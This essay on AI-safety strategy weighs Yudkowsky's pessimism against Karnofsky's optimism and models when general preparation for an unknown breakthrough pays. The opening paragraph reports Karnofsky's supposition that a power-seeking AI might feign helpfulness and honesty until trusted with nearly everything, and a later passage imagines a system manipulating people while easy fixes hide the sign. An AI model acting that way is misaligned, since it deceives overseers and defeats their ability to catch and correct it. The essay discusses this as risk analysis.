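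Karnofsky himself has strengthened the pessimists' case. In the 2025 interview he said that an AI system that wanted power might do best to be helpful and honest while people gave it more and more responsibility, and wait until it was in charge of nearly everything. He thought this would leave people who worry about alignment in an almost impossible position, because they would have no bad behaviour to point to. His story relies on catching misaligned systems while they are still about as capable as people, and a system that waits could get through that period unnoticed.

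Ngo, one of the optimists, wrote that debating Yudkowsky had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of what Yudkowsky said about how hard it is to coordinate.

Yudkowsky has also warned against being impressed by the number of ways things might go well. He set up a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, asking *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* For an outcome to count as "okay", existing people must escape death and other awful fates, and the future must have at least 20 percent of the value of the best possible one. Traders choose among 15 explanations. In a copy of the market from July 2025 or later, the favourite, at 17 percent, was that something simple "just works", such as training a model on human data and rewarding it for being kind. The next two were that alignment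 proves easier than Yudkowsky predicts, at 15 percent, and that people get AI to do their alignment work for them, at 13 percent.

The prices add up to about 100 percent because the question assumes that things turn out okay, so they don't measure how likely that is. Yudkowsky's warning is about a known bias, in which people assign more probability to an outcome when it is split into many parts. If a reader gives each of the 15 stories a 2 percent chance, she has given a good outcome a 30 percent chance. If the right figure for each is 0.2 percent, the total is only 3 percent. One of the 15 options is a joke about this bias, in which reality is so impressed by the long list that it allocates more probability to it. Traders priced that option at 3 percent, so the small prices probably mean little.

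The same bias can affect a pessimist who lists many ways to die, since each entry is another chance to overestimate. The warning is a good reason not to treat the number of stories as evidence on either side, but it doesn't show that any particular story is unlikely, and Karnofsky needs only one route to work.

### What to fund

The disagreement matters most to people deciding what to fund. In 2025 Karnofsky put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people remained reckless, and a given change in log odds changes the probability most at 50/50. If he is right, a project that raises the log odds by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success, but if the pessimist's model is right, it adds only 0.01 points. A funder who gives Karnofsky's view a 10 percent chance can expect about 0.25 points from a project that helps only if he is right. So ordinary safety work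 may be one of the better ways for a pessimist to prepare for her own model being wrong.

That calculation assumes the project changes something. Karnofsky expects AI companies to do some safety work for commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, so a donor who pays for the same work adds less. Yudkowsky objects that the work may do harm. In the future he described to Shah, DeepMind sees its system trying to manipulate people, and the easy fixes remove this warning sign without solving the underlying problem.

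Karnofsky says that people who think only a miracle can save them tend to care about buying time and supporting brilliant researchers with unexpected ideas. He thinks many other things help too, including security, standards, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that the miracle view appeals to people who would rather not deal with public relations. Yudkowsky's position is close to the miracle view. The large closed project he hoped to build is the sort of capacity that people would keep ready for a new idea, but he also wanted competent work on the mainline.

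By 2025 Karnofsky thought humanity was handling AI about as badly as possible, close to 0 out of 10. Still, one chapter of his interview with Wiblin is called "Holden sees less dignity but has more hope". He listed 39 projects he wanted people to work on, such as training models to deceive so that researchers could learn to detect deception, and said researchers could now usually tell whether they had solved a problem. He had joined Anthropic that year and is married to its president, and he told Wiblin he was not neutral.

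His model for this work was a farm animal campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He thought companies had kept perhaps half of the pledges or more. He wanted people to look for similarly cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt without losing the race, and thought it a shame to neglect them "because you're going for the home run". But he did not think such measures would be enough to make the risk low. He said governments would have to make every developer follow the same rules to achieve that.

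## Why not choose a hoped-for surprise and plan on it?

Karnofsky could name the developments he was hoping for, and he based his list of projects on them. A pessimist might be tempted to do the same on much weaker evidence. Most of her hope lies in her model being wrong, so she could choose the error that would help most, assume her model contains it, and plan from there.

Yudkowsky spent much of his April 2022 post arguing against planning on a hoped-for surprise. In the reasoning he objected to, someone has a plan that works only if a doubtful assumption is true. She argues that if the assumption is false, everyone will die whatever she does, so she loses nothing by assuming it is true. Yudkowsky thought that someone who reasons this way has mentally left the real world for an imaginary one that is easier to save.

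Part of the reasoning is sound, because someone choosing between two actions can ignore any case in which both lead to the same result. In the earlier example, Project B was the better choice even though it had a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. But a pessimist who chooses Project B still believes it will probably fail, whereas the schemer treats a small probability as a certainty and makes her later decisions on that basis.

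Her argument also requires that people have no other hope, or that her scheme doesn't harm it. Suppose her assumption has a 1 percent chance of being true, and her scheme would work half the time if it were. The scheme then adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival. If everything else gives people a 2.09 percent chance, as before, and the scheme uses up enough money and goodwill to cut that by a quarter, it removes 0.52 points. She would do slightly more harm than good, and she wouldn't notice, because in the world she has assumed, the other chances are worth nothing.

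Yudkowsky expected this kind of harm to be common, because people who answer every criticism with "otherwise we're doomed anyway" don't improve their plans. A commenter on the post compared them to someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As the evidence against time travel builds up, he can't bring himself to give up, so he makes plans that only make sense if time travel is possible. If he settled for a flying car, he could go back to planning for the world he lives in.

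People who plan on an assumption may also stop recognizing it as one. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* describes two versions of the habit Yudkowsky complains about. In the milder version, people admit that their assumption is questionable but say they might as well make it. In the worse version, they find reasons to think it was never questionable. Anyone whose plan depends on an assumption has a motive to move from the first version to the second.

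### Four assumptions or five chances

Yudkowsky's other objection was that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it isn't. He wrote that if there were ever a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once. In his experience, people who reasoned this way didn't even keep count of how many such assumptions they had made.

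When a reader asked how a dignified strategy differed from a clever scheme, Rob Bensinger replied that someone following a good strategy builds the most accurate picture of the world she can, even if it looks bad, while she searches for ideas that could change it. She puts most of her effort into ideas that already seem likely to work, or that would work in many different scenarios. If she can't find any, she should at least rely on a single, unusually likely miracle rather than several. Someone following a bad strategy freely adopts several optimistic assumptions that she would never have bet on, and spends her time thinking about the world in which they are all true.

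Suppose a plan needs four independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true. The chance that the plan's assumptions all hold falls from 20 percent with one assumption to 4 percent with two, 0.8 percent with three, and 0.16 percent with four. The planner may not notice the drop, because none of the four looks absurd by itself and she may feel that she is taking the same modest risk each time.

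Now suppose another group builds a capacity that would be useful after any one of five independent surprises, each with a 3 percent chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86 percent. So the group has about a 14 percent chance of needing what it built, although each surprise is much less likely than any of the planner's assumptions.

The group may have a use for its capacity and still not survive. But even if the four-assumption plan always succeeds when its assumptions hold, the group does better than the plan if the group succeeds in more than about 1.1 percent of the cases where a surprise occurs. The value of general preparation depends on how well it carries over from one surprise to another. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he put the chance of being saved by a miracle below 10 percent, largely because people seemed so unprepared to use one.

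The comparison also depends on whether the events are independent. The planner's four assumptions might all follow from one fact, such as alignment being easy, and the group's five surprises might all have the same cause.

| | Chance that all four assumptions hold (20% each) | Chance of at least one of five surprises (3% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0.16% | 14% |
| All true together or all false together | 20% | 3% |

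If the links are that close, the plan does better. Someone defending a plan with several assumptions should explain why they would be true together. If she has a good answer, she is really making one assumption, and she can check how likely it is. The same arithmetic supports Bensinger's exception for an unusually likely miracle, because a plan that needs only one assumption with a 20 percent chance of being true could do better than preparation with a 14 percent chance of being useful.

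Yudkowsky would have lowered these figures further. He wrote that in an untested field like this one, a plan that looked certain to work, even to him, might really have a 50 percent chance, and one that seemed to have a 40 percent chance would have none. He gave no data for this correction, and a careful pessimist's estimates may already include it.

### Finding an out before playing to it

People can still name the surprises they hope for. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, by Jeffrey Ladish, draws on a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering that Eli Rose had brought up in conversation. A player who is slightly behind can try to limit her losses and collect small gains. If she is far behind, playing this way will almost always just delay her loss. She should instead work out which lucky draws of her own, or unlucky draws by her opponent, would still let her win,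 and play as if one of them will happen.

Ladish added that people have to identify a real out before they can play to it, a condition his title leaves out. If they have none, they should look for one instead of settling for the nearest thing and trying to make it work. So playing to their outs might mean spending most of their time searching for alignment methods, talented researchers or policies that would give them more time. He thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy under a better name.

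Yudkowsky also distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that must work for people to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to choose one of them and start work, even if the rest seem unlikely to come together in time. For example, anyone who hopes to rely on an aligned AI system will need some way to tell whether it is aligned. A researcher can develop such a test without assuming anything about the other steps. But if she assumes the test will be easy and starts planning what the aligned system should do, she makes the mistake Yudkowsky described.

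Work on a necessary step can still have a low return. If a plan needs four independent steps with a 20 percent chance of success each, doubling the chance of one step doubles the chance of the whole plan, but only from 0.16 to 0.32 percent. Such work is worth more if several plans need the same step. A test for alignment is a good choice because almost every technical plan needs one.

Nobody can count humanity's outs the way a card player counts hers. Joe Collman, replying to *Don't die with dignity*, warned readers not to assume that an apparent out is real, or that the outs they know about are a large share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of might ruin other outs without noticing, just by forgetting to ask whether somebody else will find a better approach. Another commenter noted that a losing player's outs may include the next few turns being less devastating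 than she expects. In that case she should make ordinary good moves, because a desperate gamble could lose the game.

A card player also doesn't care how badly she loses. One reader gave the example of a drastic action that would cause a great deal of suffering. It might be worth taking if it made people 2 percent more likely to survive, but much less so if the gain were 0.02 percent. To a player who cares only about winning, it is a good move in either case. Ladish thought violent plans were almost always stupid and unlikely to work, and was frustrated that he had to say so. Collman replied that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by a few readers who got the wrong idea could outweigh the good done by many who got the right one.

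In the same discussion, Ladish admitted he didn't know of any outs, but he thought he knew some things they might require and was working on those. That is hard to distinguish from working on the mainline to prepare for an unknown miracle, which supports his claim that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about the name.

### Nineteen possible miracles

Later in 2022, *Possible miracles*, by Akash Wasil and Thomas Larsen, listed 19 ways people might still avoid doom. Wasil found many of Yudkowsky's arguments for doom compelling, and he and his colleagues had spent many hours considering ways to fail. As an exercise, he supposed that people had succeeded and asked how they did it. He drafted the list, and Larsen extended it. Wasil then worked backwards from the possibilities, asking what projects would make each one more likely or help people notice it in time.

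Four of the 19 are about new research ideas. For instance, a newcomer might approach alignment in a way that the field, which then had fewer than 300 researchers, had not thought of. To make that more likely, someone could recruit philosophers and other people from outside computer science, or look beyond the United States and Britain, where most recruiting had happened. Some training programmes were already recruiting from outside computer science. Yudkowsky was doubtful about growth in general. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of the 2021 chat, he says that more money mostly produces more low-quality work, but also that something might go right if the field had another ten people like Christiano. So this out depends on finding unusual people, and a programme that judges itself by its number of graduates could fail to find any.

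The largest group, with nine entries, covers ways alignment might be easier than expected. One is that neural networks become easier to interpret as they approach human ability. On this theory, very simple networks are easy to understand and human-level ones will think in human concepts, but the networks of 2022 fell between the two and used confused concepts of their own. A researcher can test this by applying the same interpretability methods to increasingly capable models and checking whether the results improve. Even if they do, systems well beyond human ability might not keep using human concepts. But the test is cheap to run, and a bad result would be a reason to stop counting on this possibility.

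Five entries would give people more time. In one, an AI system causes an accident before anyone builds AGI, and the companies move effort from capability to safety. Wasil and Larsen noted that company leaders might take alignment researchers more seriously if the researchers had predicted the accident. That suggests publishing specific predictions with dates, which anyone could start doing now. Researchers who say only afterwards that they had expected such an accident will get less credit. The predictions would be useful even without an accident, because they would show whose model was wrong.

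The last entry is the possibility that scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer before AGI arrives. They could then run copies of alignment researchers at 1,000 times normal speed, giving each copy a thousand years to think in a single year. But the scanning technology would have to arrive before AGI, the copies would have to be trustworthy, and they would have to solve the problem without accidentally building a dangerous AI. Wasil and Larsen pointed out the dangers themselves. Working backwards from this out produces a long chain of requirements and little that an alignment researcher could usefully do next week.

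The list's 19 entries overlap, so they aren't 19 separate chances. Deep learning giving way to some other method appears in two of the groups, and several entries about slow progress would probably come true together. Wasil also listed the possibility that an AI system could be both strong enough to help much with alignment and weak enough to align, though he thought it likely that no such system could exist. He could include each entry at the probability he gave it because he never had to assume it was true. Some of the entries have since had a chance to come true, and whether they did is an empirical question.

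### Words and motives

Much of the argument has been about how these words affect the people who use them. Wasil himself worried that "miracle" suggested a chance below 1 percent and encouraged people to wait and hope. He considered "reasons for hope" and "possible victory conditions", but found them too cheerful for ideas he had so little confidence in. To keep people from just waiting for a miracle, he asked them to propose projects that would make one more likely.

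Ladish objected that "dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, which is what he found when he searched for the phrase online. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a related objection. In his example, your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault, and somebody tells you to look for dignified plans, in case the door was badly installed, but not to expect to open it. Turner thought you would do better to look for plans that get her out, and that you could do this while remembering how poor the odds were. This would also make you more likely to find the good dignified plans. He worried that anyone who gets credit for trying can stop too early, like a person who wants a million dollars, buys a lottery ticket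 and says he did his best.

Yudkowsky was more worried about how hope affects judgment. If a researcher can only keep working when she sees a reasonable way out, she will tend to find one whether or not it exists. He therefore told readers not to set their hearts on survival, and offered them a goal they could reach. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defends this as a remedy for a common weakness. People who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. It would be better to overcome this tendency, but few people manage it. A commenter on Ladish's post added that if a miracle comes, it may come in the last months before AGI, when people who have already faced the likelihood of death will be less likely to panic.

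The evidence for all these claims is anecdotal. Some readers of the April post found it crushing. Others said it had persuaded them to work on alignment, because they had assumed that experts had the problem under control, and one set aside four days to find out whether he could contribute. People who comment on such a post aren't a fair sample, and nobody seems to have checked what they did next. Bensinger suggested that people try different attitudes and keep the one that works for them. He had needed to mourn for a while himself, but didn't want to feel that way every hour while he worked. He expected many people who had absorbed Yudkowsky's warning to do better work if they then thought in terms of outs.

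That seems right, because a reason to act is different from an estimate of the odds. Turner accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument and still wanted to play to win. He proposed listing the possible miracles by probability, working out what people would need to use each one, and training researchers accordingly. Yudkowsky's warning applies when someone raises her estimate of a miracle's probability because she needs it to be high.

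### When a list becomes a bet

A MIRI staff member who explained the April post also recommended thinking through the more plausible miracles, the evidence that would quickly show one to be real, and how people should respond. The most useful part of such a list is the evidence to look for. If researchers decide in advance what result would show that networks are becoming easier to read, they can notice it sooner and will find it harder to explain away a failure.

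People are betting on an entry in the list when they commit resources that will be useful only if that entry comes true. That can be reasonable. One commenter on MIRI's strategy wanted more research that would probably fail but would help a great deal in the real world if it succeeded. Such research is a long shot because the work is hard, and the researcher can be honest about that. It is different from a project that might go smoothly but would matter only in a world that probably doesn't exist.

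A whole field can also make bets that would be reckless for a single planner. If 50 researchers each pursue a different out with a 1 percent chance of being real, and the outs are independent, the chance that at least one is real is about 39 percent. Each researcher will probably waste her effort, and each can know this. One reader of *Don't die with dignity* doubted that the approach would work so well in practice, and imagined a hundred people without shared leadership getting in one another's way. The 39 percent figure does depend on the researchers not damaging one another's chances. A researcher who spends ten years on one unlikely out risks mostly her own time, but if she starts a public panic because her plan needs one, she also puts the other 49 researchers' chances at risk.

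## When does preparation pay if the surprise cannot be named?

People can rarely use a helpful surprise on the day it arrives. Preparation is worthwhile if it gets enough of the work done beforehand for people to finish the rest before the opportunity passes. Its value depends on how long such opportunities last. Nobody knows that for AI, but we can use a simple model to see which guesses matter.

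Suppose that windows last 12 months on average, and that an open window is equally likely to close in any given month, however long it has been open. Their lengths then follow an exponential distribution, with many short windows and a few very long ones. If the work takes w months and the average window lasts m months, the chance of finishing in time is

P(finished in time) = e^(−w/m)

where e is about 2.718. A group that starts from nothing and needs 24 months has a chance of e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. Now suppose another group has already hired researchers, bought computing power and practised working together, so that it needs only 6 months whatever the surprise turns out to be. Its chance is e^(−0.5), or 60.7 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that any such surprise occurs, this general preparation adds 0.05 × (0.607 − 0.135), or about 2.4 percentage points, to the chance that people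 get to use one.

Someone else might prepare for a single surprise that she can name. In the 2021 chat, Steve Omohundro called large neural networks a temporary phase. He hoped developers would soon move to designs precise enough for people to prove that they were safe. Anyone who shared that hope could write the proof-checking tools in advance. Suppose that she would then need only 1 month of work after the change, and that the change has a 1 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her preparation raises her chance of finishing in time from 13.5 to 92 percent, but it adds only about 0.8 points overall because the surprise is so unlikely. Preparing for that one surprise would add more than general preparation if its chance reached about 3 percent. Omohundro would presumably have put it well above that. Yudkowsky told him that it would take a total shift in how people build AI, and that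 even then they would still be far from safe. Given their different beliefs, Omohundro's choice to specialise and Yudkowsky's choice not to were both right.

### What drives the result

The comparison assumes that both kinds of preparation cost the same. If the general kind costs more than three times as much, specialising gives more for the money. The comparison also assumes that the general group's skills suit every surprise equally well. If they suited only half of the surprises, the gain would fall to 1.2 points, and a named surprise would need only a 1.5 percent chance of happening for specialising in it to do better.

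The length of the average window matters in a less obvious way.

| Average window | Gain from general preparation | Gain from specialised preparation | Chance at which specialising wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.9% |
| 12 months | 2.4 points | 0.8 points | 3.0% |
| 5 years | 1.2 points | 0.3 points | 3.7% |

General preparation helps less when windows are very short, because even the group that needs 6 months usually runs out of time, or very long, because the unprepared group often succeeds anyway. With these amounts of work, the gain is largest when the average window is about 13 months, so the example's 12-month average makes general preparation look more useful than most other averages would.

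The exponential distribution of window lengths is also a guess. If the lengths were instead spread evenly over Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years, the unprepared group would never finish in time, while the prepared group would finish in about 86 percent of cases. General preparation would then add 4.3 points.

Under the exponential version, a group that prepares only enough to save 9 months of work instead of 18 gets about a third of the benefit. Each month saved multiplies the chance of finishing by about 1.09, so each additional month adds more than the one before. A funder who divides a small budget among many half-built teams may therefore get little from any of them.

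### A vaccine in 66 days

The 24 months and the 6 months are invented, but researchers at Moderna, a biotechnology company, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) really did prepare for something they couldn't fully predict. They were working on coronavirus vaccines before anyone had heard of COVID-19. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how useful this work was when the new virus appeared.

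Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike in its earlier shape. While studying MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, the researchers had found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids held it in this shape. The same two replacements worked on the SARS virus and another human coronavirus. The researchers had also made an mRNA vaccine, which gave cells instructions for making the altered MERS spike, and it had protected mice from a lethal dose of the MERS virus.

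The genetic sequence of the new virus came out on 10 January 2020. Within a day the team had made the same two replacements in the virus's spike on a computer, without further experiments. Within five days they had begun production for human use. The first batch was ready 42 days after they chose the sequence, according to Moderna's *mRNA-1273 delivered from Company’s cGMP facility in 42 days from sequence selection* (2020). The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 66 days after the sequence came out. NIH (2020) credited the speed to the earlier studies of SARS and MERS.

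The account comes from the people who made the vaccine, and nobody can test what would have happened without their earlier research. But their comparison with conventional protein vaccines is reasonable. Making the cells and purified protein for a conventional vaccine usually takes more than a year, while a factory can make mRNA vaccines in weeks. The researchers also saved time by starting production while they were still testing the vaccine in mice, at the risk of having to throw away the first batch.

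This surprise had been partly named in advance. Researchers had long predicted that a coronavirus would cause a pandemic, and the new virus was the third of its genus to cause serious human disease in 20 years. The team had chosen MERS as a prototype for learning how to make vaccines against related viruses. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families that infect people. If the pandemic had come from one of those, the mRNA method would still have helped, but the work on coronavirus spikes probably wouldn't have. So the case supports preparing for a class of surprises more than preparing for surprises in general. An alignment group could similarly prepare for any discovery that lets people read a network's goals, without knowing how the discovery will work.

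The 66 days also cover only the time to the first dose. The peer-reviewed results of the large trial, which put the vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic disease at 94.1 percent, appeared on 30 December (NIH, *Peer-reviewed report on Moderna COVID-19 vaccine publishes*, 2020), almost a year after the sequence came out. Earlier research could speed up the design and manufacturing, but nobody could test a vaccine against a virus that didn't exist yet. An alignment method might have a similar delay if people can test it properly only on the system they want to use it on. That delay would matter more than it did for the vaccine, which could still save many people if it arrived late, because in Yudkowsky's account a late alignment method saves nobody.

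### Knowing enough to notice

The model counts time from when the surprise occurs, but people can't begin work until they notice it. If the group that needs 6 months takes 3 months to see that a result matters, its chance of finishing in time drops from 60.7 to 47.2 percent.

Companies have to prepare for discoveries made elsewhere that they cannot name in advance. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company's ability to recognise outside knowledge, take it in and use it depends largely on what its staff already know about related subjects. In their example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively, partly because they already understood the concepts behind it.

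For cases where nobody knows which field the next useful discovery will come from, Cohen and Levinthal recommended having people with varied backgrounds, because some of the new information is then more likely to connect with something they know. They warned against leaving one person to follow outside research for everyone else, since in a fast-changing field that person may not know who could use a result. Experience outside one's own field also has to be substantial. Japanese companies often moved research staff into manufacturing or marketing for several years, and a short visit would not have had the same effect.

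Cohen and Levinthal thought that hiring experts only once they are needed worked poorly for complex technical knowledge, because new staff take a long time to become useful and much of what they need to know about an organisation is unwritten. This weakens the case for saving money and hiring after the surprise, which otherwise looks like the most flexible preparation. They also described "lockout", in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to recognise signs that the field has become important. By the time it realises, catching up may cost more than it is worth.

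Their evidence is indirect. They reasoned that if companies do research partly to learn from outsiders, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is valuable but hard to absorb. Data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers from 1975 to 1977 mostly fitted this prediction. Research spending rose more with the importance of basic science, which is seldom aimed at a company's needs, than with the importance of applied science. But they measured only spending, not whether the companies recognised or used any particular discovery. Their theory is also of limited help in preparing for an unknown surprise, because the knowledge a group already has must be related to the surprise to be useful. A group would be almost as unprepared as everyone else for a surprise from a field that none of its members understood.

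### First in the index

People can also have the right capacity and fail to use it. In October 2019, about two months before the COVID-19 outbreak, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the index used 140 questions, on topics from laboratories to whether a country had practised its emergency plans. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100. The average was 40.2, and NTI warned in *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) that no country was fully prepared.

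By June 2020 two rich countries, the United States and Britain, were among those with the most Covid-19 cases, while Jamaica and Fiji had virtually eliminated the disease despite ranking among the least prepared, as *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* pointed out. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* tested whether countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per million people. The correlation up to July 2020 was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Other researchers found that countries with higher scores had more deaths, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

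These comparisons don't show that preparation was useless or harmful. They mostly use early figures, and a country's recorded deaths also depended on its population's age, how soon the virus arrived and how carefully officials counted. Differences between rich and poor countries could explain part of the result, but they can't easily explain all of it. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* looked only at OECD members, which are mostly rich, and still found that the index didn't predict their responses.

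NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, written during the first months of the pandemic, defended the organisation's index but conceded that "capacity alone is insufficient if that capacity isn't fully leveraged". NTI had an interest in defending its work, but the index did contain warnings. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government, but its strong laboratories and disease surveillance outweighed these weaknesses in its overall score.

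Adding up scores is a poor way to measure readiness when every step has to work. Suppose a response needs four independent steps, whose chances of success are 95, 95, 95 and 10 percent. The average is about 74 percent, but the chance that all four succeed is under 9 percent. A high total can hide a weak step in the same way in NTI's scores, although they aren't probabilities. Rehearsing the whole response and timing it would be a better test.

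The window model also leaves out this step, because it assumes that a group able to use a surprise will do so. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the people in charge let the group act, the gain from general preparation falls from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Raising that chance from 50 to 80 percent would then add 0.9 points if the group is prepared, but only 0.2 if it isn't. Political trust therefore helps a group more if it has already done the technical work.

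The country that did badly in the outbreak also produced one of the fastest vaccines. A few expert teams could design and test a vaccine, whereas controlling the outbreak required millions of people to trust officials and change their behaviour. The same difference may matter for AI. Using a technical breakthrough within a single closed project would be more like developing the vaccine, while using a brief political opening to agree a treaty would be more like controlling the outbreak.

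### What is a delay for?

Preparation shortens the work needed to use a surprise, while a delay can lengthen the time available for that work. Once a surprise has arrived, a month saved by preparation is worth about as much as a month added by delay. Before then, a delay also gives the surprise more time to arrive. Yudkowsky's two comments on delay in the 2021 chat seem to conflict. He thought an extra year was worth having because "maybe the horse will sing", but he also asked what a delay gained by frightening the public would be for.

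In the usual version of the fable, the condemned man who must teach the horse to sing tells a friend that within a year the king may die, the horse may die, he may die himself, or the horse may sing. Most of these outcomes require nothing from him. The king's death, for example, could save him even if he never gave the horse a lesson. An alignment breakthrough, by contrast, saves nobody until people have done the work it requires.

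Suppose the 5 percent chance of a surprise is spread over ten years, at about half a percentage point a year. If nobody has prepared, an extra year adds only 0.07 points to the chance that people use a surprise. If the group that needs 6 months is ready, the same year adds 0.3 points, more than four times as much. A delay could add even more, up to the full 2.4 points in the example, if it gave an unprepared group time to get ready before any surprise came. So the answer to Yudkowsky's question is much stronger if people use the extra time to prepare than if they only wait.

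Delay was useful in the early months of COVID-19. Quarantine, masks and distancing slowed infections but did not make many people immune. Corbett and colleagues wrote that if immunity came only from infection, more than 40 million people could die even at a fatality rate of 1 percent. Slowing the virus was much more valuable because researchers were working on a vaccine that might arrive before most people caught it. In March 2020 nobody knew whether any vaccine would work, but people could already point to a trial in Seattle as a reason to delay.

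The two delays Yudkowsky discussed also had different downsides. His remark about the horse was about leading AI developers choosing to hold back together, which would sacrifice relatively little. He expected a fear campaign to use up "a tremendous amount of goodwill". One guest replied that public opposition had probably delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought this was a bad precedent, because the public had rejected even the good uses and the research had moved to other countries. Fear of AI might also lead officials to insist that their own country build AGI first.

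The model gives a rough idea of how much goodwill a delay is worth. If a fear campaign gave the prepared group three extra months after a surprise, its chance of finishing in time would rise from 60.7 to 77.9 percent. But the campaign would do more harm than good if it cut the group's chance of being allowed to run the project by more than 22 percent. A two-year delay would make the group certain to finish in time, so the campaign would be worthwhile unless it cut the chance of permission by more than 39 percent. A long delay could therefore be worth a moderate loss of goodwill, but not if research moves abroad, because the group would then gain no extra time.

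### The price of being ready

In the example, the general group has a 95 percent chance of never getting the surprise it prepared for. If its members only wait, their salaries are wasted and the best of them will probably leave. The vaccine researchers avoided this problem because they already had a disease to work on. The Seattle institute that ran the first trial had been an NIH trial centre since 2007, and its lead investigator told NIH that this experience had prepared the institute. Cohen and Levinthal write that companies often gain the ability to use outside discoveries as a by-product of their own research or manufacturing. This is a good argument for Yudkowsky's advice to work on the mainline. A team that does useful research every week is cheaper to keep than one held in reserve, and it may also be better at noticing when something has changed.

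Plans also go out of date. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, than like GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He thought MuZero could make use of more computing power in a way that GPT-3 could not. Companies instead built their leading systems around language models, so a team that had designed its tools only for systems like MuZero would have had to redo much of its work. Suppose that each year, changes in AI undo 6 of the 18 months the general group saved. If the group doesn't maintain its preparations, its chance of finishing in time falls from 60.7 to 36.8 percent in the first year and is back to 13.5 percent after three years. Regular maintenance therefore matters more than it may seem, because about half the benefit disappears in the first year.

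The most serious drawback of preparation is that it can make the danger arrive sooner. People who want experience with powerful AI systems may make those systems more powerful, or teach others how to. Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up when they publish results to earn status and higher salaries. They use up a little by announcing a result, more by explaining how they got it, and most by releasing the model.

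In the exponential model, only the ratio between the work and the average window matters. Preparation that cuts the work from 24 months to 6 is therefore worthless if it also cuts the average window from 12 months to 3. If it cuts the window only to 8 months, the gain falls from 2.4 points to 1.7. Even 1.7 is an overestimate, because work that brings AGI closer also leaves fewer years in which a helpful surprise could happen.

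## What research capacity must exist before a technical surprise?

Yudkowsky's one concrete proposal in 2021 was a large closed machine-learning project, in which trustworthy people would work together and publish none of their results. It was a way to prepare for a breakthrough without bringing AGI closer.

In MIRI's transcript, a guest in the chat asks which of these requirements Anthropic failed to meet. Yudkowsky answers that Anthropic looked like a package deal, while he wanted to choose his colleagues from people he or someone else had vetted. If Anthropic let him work with five particular employees on a project closed off from the rest of the company, that might be a step towards what he had in mind. He wasn't sure the company had the time, or any interest in AI work beyond scaling up existing designs.

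The guest thought this sounded achievable because DeepMind and OpenAI probably didn't publish everything anyway, five trustworthy people with the right skills shouldn't be impossible to find, and money could buy computing power. Another guest suggested Redwood Research, an alignment organisation then a couple of months old with only a handful of technical staff. Yudkowsky hadn't ruled it out, but as far as he knew it had not shown that it could build even something like GPT-3. He wanted a team that could build AI systems close to the best in the world, as well as having secrecy and good character.

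### Why he wanted to close early

Yudkowsky pictured the first AGI becoming more capable as its operators added computing power. For an extended period, its builders would not have aligned it well enough to add much more without killing everyone. Even after an alignment breakthrough, they would need time to improve the system's alignment before anyone else reached the same point and added computing power to their own.

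Publication uses up that time, especially when a company releases the code and trained model. But researchers earn status and pay by publishing, and Yudkowsky thought it was futile to ask everybody to act against their incentives.

A company might publish as usual and stop only when its system was obviously going to become AGI. Yudkowsky thought a rival might by then need just three more months of work. Other groups would follow, and each would have to decide whether to hold back. He imagined the first three groups showing restraint and the fourth ending the world. If each group independently had an 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would do so is about 41 percent for four groups and 11 percent for ten.

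Closing early has a drawback he didn't discuss. Nobody can be sure in advance which results will matter, so a laboratory that closes years ahead will hide a lot of harmless work. But it can still publish that work later, whereas publishing a dangerous result is irreversible.

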